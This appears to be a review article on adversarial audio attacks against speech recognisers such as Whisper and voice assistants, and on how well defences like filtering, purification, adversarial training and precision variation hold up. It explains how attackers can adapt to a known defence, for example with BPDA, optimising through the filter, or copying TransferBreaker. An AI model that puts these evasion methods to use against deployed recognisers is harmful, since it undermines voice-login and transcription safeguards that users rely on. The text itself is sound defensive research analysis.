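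Some of the transcripts were fluent. A Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late was transcribed as a credit for volunteer subtitlers, followed by thanks for watching. These results mean that a company that builds on a public model gets little protection from keeping its own version secret, at least against attacks that only cause errors. Nafez and colleagues did not test targeted attacks, and all their tests were digital.

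However, closely related models do not always share weaknesses. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) describes attacks on programs that remove noise from speech. Hidden perturbations did not transfer even between three available versions of the same program, and those computed on two versions only slightly worsened the third's output. The muting sounds for Whisper fit the same pattern.

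The best results for attackers show that computed perturbations can transfer to recognisers they weren't computed on. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021), an attack that never queried its targets fooled five commercial voice assistants over the air 52% of the time on average. Fang and colleagues report 100% success on four online services, 16 open recognisers and, over the air, commercial voice-controlled devices. Their over-the-air perturbations were far quieter than DUAP's, with an average SNR of 15.8 dB. They used several surrogate recognisers, while DUAP used one. But their attack isn't universal, so it needs a new calculation for each recording.

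## Defences and how much they cost ordinary speech

A defence is useful only if it stops the attack and leaves ordinary speech recognisable. Li and colleagues measured both for four simple defences against AdvPulse, each of which alters the audio before it reaches the recogniser. A low-pass filter removes everything above a cut-off frequency. Quantisation rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of 256, 512 or 1,024, which leaves at most 256, 128 or 64 of the 65,536 possible values. MP3 compression discards detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. Down-sampling keeps fewer samples per second and then reconstructs the missing ones.

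Each of 200 command clips and 154 speaker clips was attacked nine times, once for each wrong label, by adding a pulse at a random delay. This gave 1,800 attacked command recordings and 1,386 attacked speaker recordings, all tested digitally.

| Defence | Commands, accuracy on clean speech | Commands, attack success | Speakers, accuracy on clean speech | Speakers, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
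| None | 87.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Low-pass filter, 8 kHz | – | – | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| Low-pass filter, 4 kHz | 87.5% | 98.0% | 72.0% | 90.2% |
| Low-pass filter, 2 kHz | 87.5% | 98.0% | 51.9% | 80.8% |
| Steps of 256 | 84.0% | 98.8% | 77.9% | 98.4% |
| Steps of 512 | 83.0% | 98.7% | 43.5% | 96.0% |
| Steps of 1,024 | 74.0% | 96.8% | 18.2% | 77.5% |
| MP3 compression | 88.0% | 98.0% | 52.6% | 26.3% |
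| Down-sampling to 16 kHz | – | – | 29.9% | 21.0% |
| Down-sampling to 8 kHz | 88.0% | 97.9% | 11.7% | 10.5% |

The attack on the command classifier worked at least 96.8% of the time against every defence, and the defence that weakened it most also lowered accuracy on clean speech by 13 percentage points. The pulses still worked with everything above 2,000 Hz removed, so they do not depend on the high frequencies of birdsong. This weakens the idea that they worked in a moving car because their energy lay above the road noise.

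For the speaker recogniser, MP3 compression cut the attack's success rate from 98.9% to 26.3%, but it also cut accuracy on clean speech from 98.0% to 52.6%. Down-sampling to 8 kHz stopped the recogniser from working at all. Its accuracy and the attack's success rate both fell to almost exactly 10%, the rate expected from random guessing among the ten enrolled speakers.

Some of this damage may be avoidable. An 8 kHz low-pass filter and down-sampling to 16 kHz both keep frequencies up to about 8 kHz, yet accuracy was 93.5% with the filter and 29.9% with down-sampling. The filter reduces higher frequencies gradually, while down-sampling removes them completely. If the recogniser uses the logarithm of the energy in each band, as most do, an empty band produces an extreme value that was absent from its training data. Retraining it on down-sampled or compressed speech might restore much of the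 accuracy. Li and colleagues do not report trying this, so their results show the accuracy lost when these defences are added to an existing recogniser, and may overstate the loss for one designed around them.

### Training through the defence

The pulses in these tests were computed without regard to any defence. An attacker who knows the defence *D* can include it in the calculation and minimise

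$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\Big[\ell\big(f(D(x+S_\tau\delta)),\,t\big)\Big]$$

where the other symbols are those of AdvPulse. If *D* is a low-pass filter, the program learns to put the pulse's energy below the cut-off, because energy above it no longer affects the loss. Li and colleagues point out that lowering the upper limit of AdvPulse's own band-pass filter would have the same effect. If the defence is random, the attacker can average over many random versions of it, as expectation over transformation does with rooms.

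Rounding seems to block this method because it has no useful derivative. With steps of 256, every sample between 896 and 1,152 becomes 1,024, so changing a sample from 1,000 to 1,001 doesn't change the output. The calculated slope is therefore zero and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the sample.

The attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The program applies the real rounding when it computes the recogniser's output, but replaces it with a smooth function when it computes the slope. The simplest replacement assumes that the output rises by one whenever the input rises by one. This is wrong for a single small step but roughly right over many, since a sample that keeps rising will eventually pass 1,152 and be rounded to 1,280. The attacker can treat MP3 compression in the same way.

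Li and colleagues describe these adaptive attacks but do not test them. The 26.3% success rate under MP3 compression is therefore for an attacker who did not expect compression, and one who did would probably succeed more often.

### Looking for a reused sound

Defences can also exploit features that prefix attacks share. Liu and colleagues discuss several such features for GhostPrefix. They report an observation about one of them, short clicks, and only propose the others.

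The paper reports that clicks, claps or brief tones played over the prefix "noticeably lower" its success, and suggests that a server could add such sounds to the start of each recording. But it doesn't give the attack's success rate with these sounds, or the error rate for clean speech, which they would also disturb if the person was already talking. The attack was trained with steady noise but no clicks, so an attacker could probably recover some of the lost success by adding clicks to the training.

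Fingerprinting relies on the attack being universal. A service that receives many recordings could compare the first second of each and flag a sound that keeps recurring. An attack computed separately for each recording would not produce a recurring sound. However, real notification tones recur too, and GhostPrefix imitates them, so false alarms are likely. The method also suits a large online service better than a single laptop running Whisper, which has few recordings to compare. An attacker could also compute a different prefix for each victim.

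Other proposed defences check whether the first tokens of the transcript match the audio, or make certain special tokens less likely. Forbidding the end token at the first step would prevent an empty transcript. But a recogniser needs that token when nobody has spoken, and Whisper already tends to output words that nobody said when the audio is silent. An attacker could also get around the ban by aiming for one harmless word followed by the end token.

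Liu and colleagues also suggest running a CTC decoder alongside one that writes token by token, and rejecting the transcript if they disagree. This should work better against prefixes that mute or replace a transcript than against those that insert a phrase. Muting and replacing rely on the token-by-token decoder stopping early, which Lu and colleagues could almost never make a CTC recogniser do. GhostPrefix can insert phrases into CTC transcripts as well, so an attacker might find one prefix that inserts the same phrase into both. Nobody has reported measuring how often the two decoders disagree on ordinary speech, so it is unclear how many legitimate transcripts this defence would reject.

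### A live voice and a replay detector

Some voice-login systems look for signs that a voice came from a loudspeaker. *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (2021) describes an attack designed for a system whose server sends the user an unpredictable text, such as random digits, to read aloud. The system then checks whether the voice is a replay, whether the words match the text and whether the voice belongs to the claimed person.

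A prepared recording is likely to fail at least one of the first two checks. In this attack, the attacker instead reads the text live while a laptop beside them plays a universal perturbation that changes only whose voice the system recognises. The attacker's voice reaches the microphone without passing through a loudspeaker.

The words must stay recognisable, so a second stage of the optimisation reduces the perturbation's average strength across the spectrum while keeping the false identity. In a meeting room, with the attacker 1.7 m from the microphone, Google's speech recogniser had a word error rate of 11.4% without the perturbation and 15.0% with it. Random noise with the same peak level raised the rate to 17.8%.

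The replay detector had won the relevant part of ASVspoof 2019, a public competition for detecting fake and replayed voices. It accepted 67.7% of 120 recordings of the live attack, compared with 37.7% of 45 recordings from earlier attacks played entirely from a loudspeaker. The attacker had not used the detector to compute the perturbation, so the attack was not adapted to the detector.

The difference is large, but the two sets of recordings came from different attacks, and only three volunteers took part in the live one. The paper also doesn't report how often the detector accepted the same people speaking without any perturbation, so it is unclear whether the perturbation caused the remaining 32% of rejections or the detector often rejects real customers in that room.

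Replay detection has an even more basic weakness against AdvPulse and GhostPrefix. In both attacks the voice is the victim's own live speech, so a detector would have to react to the chirp or chime in the background. Rejecting every recording that contains one would make a phone hard to use.

### Purification and retraining against the muting sound

Purification tries to remove the attacker's sound and restore the original recording. *De-AntiFake* (2025) divides the methods into those that transform the audio, such as filtering and compression, and those that reconstruct it with a trained model. It calls transformations easy to use but ineffective. AudioPure, a reconstruction method, adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model trained on clean audio. According to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio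 Deepfake Detection* (2026), AudioPure was developed for single-word commands, and a later method, WavePurifier, extends the approach to longer speech.

Adversarial training changes the recogniser instead. Engineers compute attacks on it during training and teach it to give the correct transcript anyway.

In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao and colleagues tested both approaches against the universal sound that mutes Whisper and against their own attack, which alters the speech itself and must be recalculated for each recording. The table gives word error rates for Whisper small on English audiobooks, all from digital tests.

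| Defence | Clean speech | Muting sound | Altered speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 99.52% | 75.43% |
| Adversarial training, four versions | 5.70–5.86% | 5.94–6.11% | 67.23–71.26% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.45% | 7.52% | 68.39% |
| WaveGuard (audio transformations) | 6.76% | 7.62% | 57.03% |
| AudioPure | 6.17% | 6.80% | 70.86% |
| Vote between numerical precisions | 4.80% | 79.52% | 78.60% |

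Every defence except the vote almost completely stopped the muting sound from working, but added one or two errors per hundred words of clean speech. Even a plain low-pass filter worked, contrary to the conclusion in *De-AntiFake*.

But Liao and colleagues computed the muting sound on the undefended Whisper small and then tested it on the defended versions, so the attack was not adapted to the defence. Raina and colleagues had found that such sounds do not transfer between versions of Whisper at all, so any substantial change to the weights might have disabled this one. The study does not report a comparison with Whisper small after the same amount of further training on ordinary speech, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from the adversarial part of the training.

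The altered speech was not adapted to the defences either, and it still caused error rates of 57% to 79%. A defence that works against an added sound may therefore fail against other kinds of attack.

The same study's results for Mandarin are hard to trust. With AudioPure, the character error rate was 27.67% on clean speech but only 5.96% on speech with the muting sound. The low-pass filter and WaveGuard also appear to have produced better transcripts of attacked speech than of clean speech. Adding an attack should not improve a transcript, so the table may contain an error, and it is not known how much purification degrades transcripts of clean Mandarin speech.

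Wong and Shen got a weaker result from low-pass filtering. They used a quieter muting sound on the smallest English version of Whisper, and without a filter it muted every recording.

| Cut-off frequency | Recordings muted |
|---|---|
| No filter | 100% |
| 7.5 kHz | 99.5% |
| 7 kHz | 35% |
| 6.5 kHz | 37% |
| 6 kHz | 55.5% |
| 5 kHz | 55% |

The filter hardly changed the error rate on clean speech, which stayed at about 57%. That rate is so high that it may have hidden small losses in accuracy. Mu-law compression, which telephone systems use to store each sample in fewer bits, gave no protection.

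Oddly, a 5 kHz filter protected less well than a 7 kHz one, though it removes more of the sound. Most of these results come from single runs, so chance may explain the pattern. Wong and Shen see the filter as a possible basis for stronger defences, but they did not let the attacker adapt to it. GhostPrefix already trains for playback with filters whose upper limits are drawn at random from a range that covers every cut-off in the table, which suggests that such a basis would be fragile.

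### Changing the arithmetic

A recogniser can store its numbers in several formats that round them differently. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, picked one of three formats at random for each recording. A finely tuned perturbation should fail when the rounding changes, while ordinary speech should be transcribed the same way.

Carlini and Wagner's method produced a targeted perturbation for each of 100 recordings. In the format the attacker used, nearly all the perturbed recordings produced the exact target. In a randomly chosen format, the success rate fell to between 34% and 73%, depending on the recogniser. It could hardly fall below a third, because the random choice matches the attacker's format one time in three.

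The defence changed Whisper's word error rate on clean speech by at most 0.02 percentage points. The largest increase was for an older encoder-decoder model, whose rate rose from 2.9% to 3.8%.

Pizarro and colleagues also built a detector that transcribes each recording in all three formats and measures how much the transcripts differ. When they let the attacker adapt by optimising the perturbation for all three formats at once, the attack always produced its target and the detector did no better than chance.

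Combining the detector with a measure of the recogniser's uncertainty did not stop the adaptive attack either, but it made the perturbation much louder. In tests on German, the average ratio of speech to perturbation over short segments fell from 19–20 dB without a defence to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB. Pizarro and colleagues argue that people would easily hear the attack at this level. Audibility is an obstacle to hiding a command in a recording, but it matters less for live attacks such as GhostPrefix, which rely on people mistaking an audible sound for an everyday one.

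The method also did little against a universal sound. In Liao and colleagues' table, the vote between precisions, apparently a version of the same defence, left the muting sound with an error rate of 79.52%. A perturbation that works on thousands of recordings probably depends less on exact rounding than one fitted to a single recording.

### When the attacker copies the defence

Nafez and colleagues, who had shown how well attacks computed on a public recogniser transfer to fine-tuned versions of it, developed TransferBreaker to protect those versions. In simplified form, their training minimises

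$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+4\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)+2.5\,\big\lVert h(x+\delta)-h_{\text{public}}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

where *y* is the correct transcript and *h* the recogniser's internal representation of the sound, with the squared distance averaged over its elements. The first term rewards correct transcripts of clean speech and the second correct transcripts of attacked speech. The third keeps the representation of attacked speech close to the public model's representation of the clean recording. Half of the perturbations δ are computed on the public model, and the rest on a mixture of the public model and the one in training.

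| Training | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, attacked speech |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

Averaged over four recognisers and three languages, TransferBreaker adds 2.5 errors per hundred words of clean speech, fewer than standard adversarial training, and gives better protection.

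Nafez and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows the defence. This attacker applies TransferBreaker to the public model with their own speech data and computes the perturbations on the resulting model. For the three recognisers tested in Polish and Portuguese, the average error rate rose from about 24% with the original attack to 43% with the adapted one. A simpler version of the defence, trained only on perturbations from the public model, worked just as well against the original attack, but the error rate reached 57% with the adapted one.

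TransferBreaker therefore keeps part of its benefit when the attacker copies it, unlike the precision detector. But a universal prefix would be a different test, because each of these perturbations was computed for one recording. That difference could matter, since *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification* warns that retraining often protects mainly against the attacks used in training.
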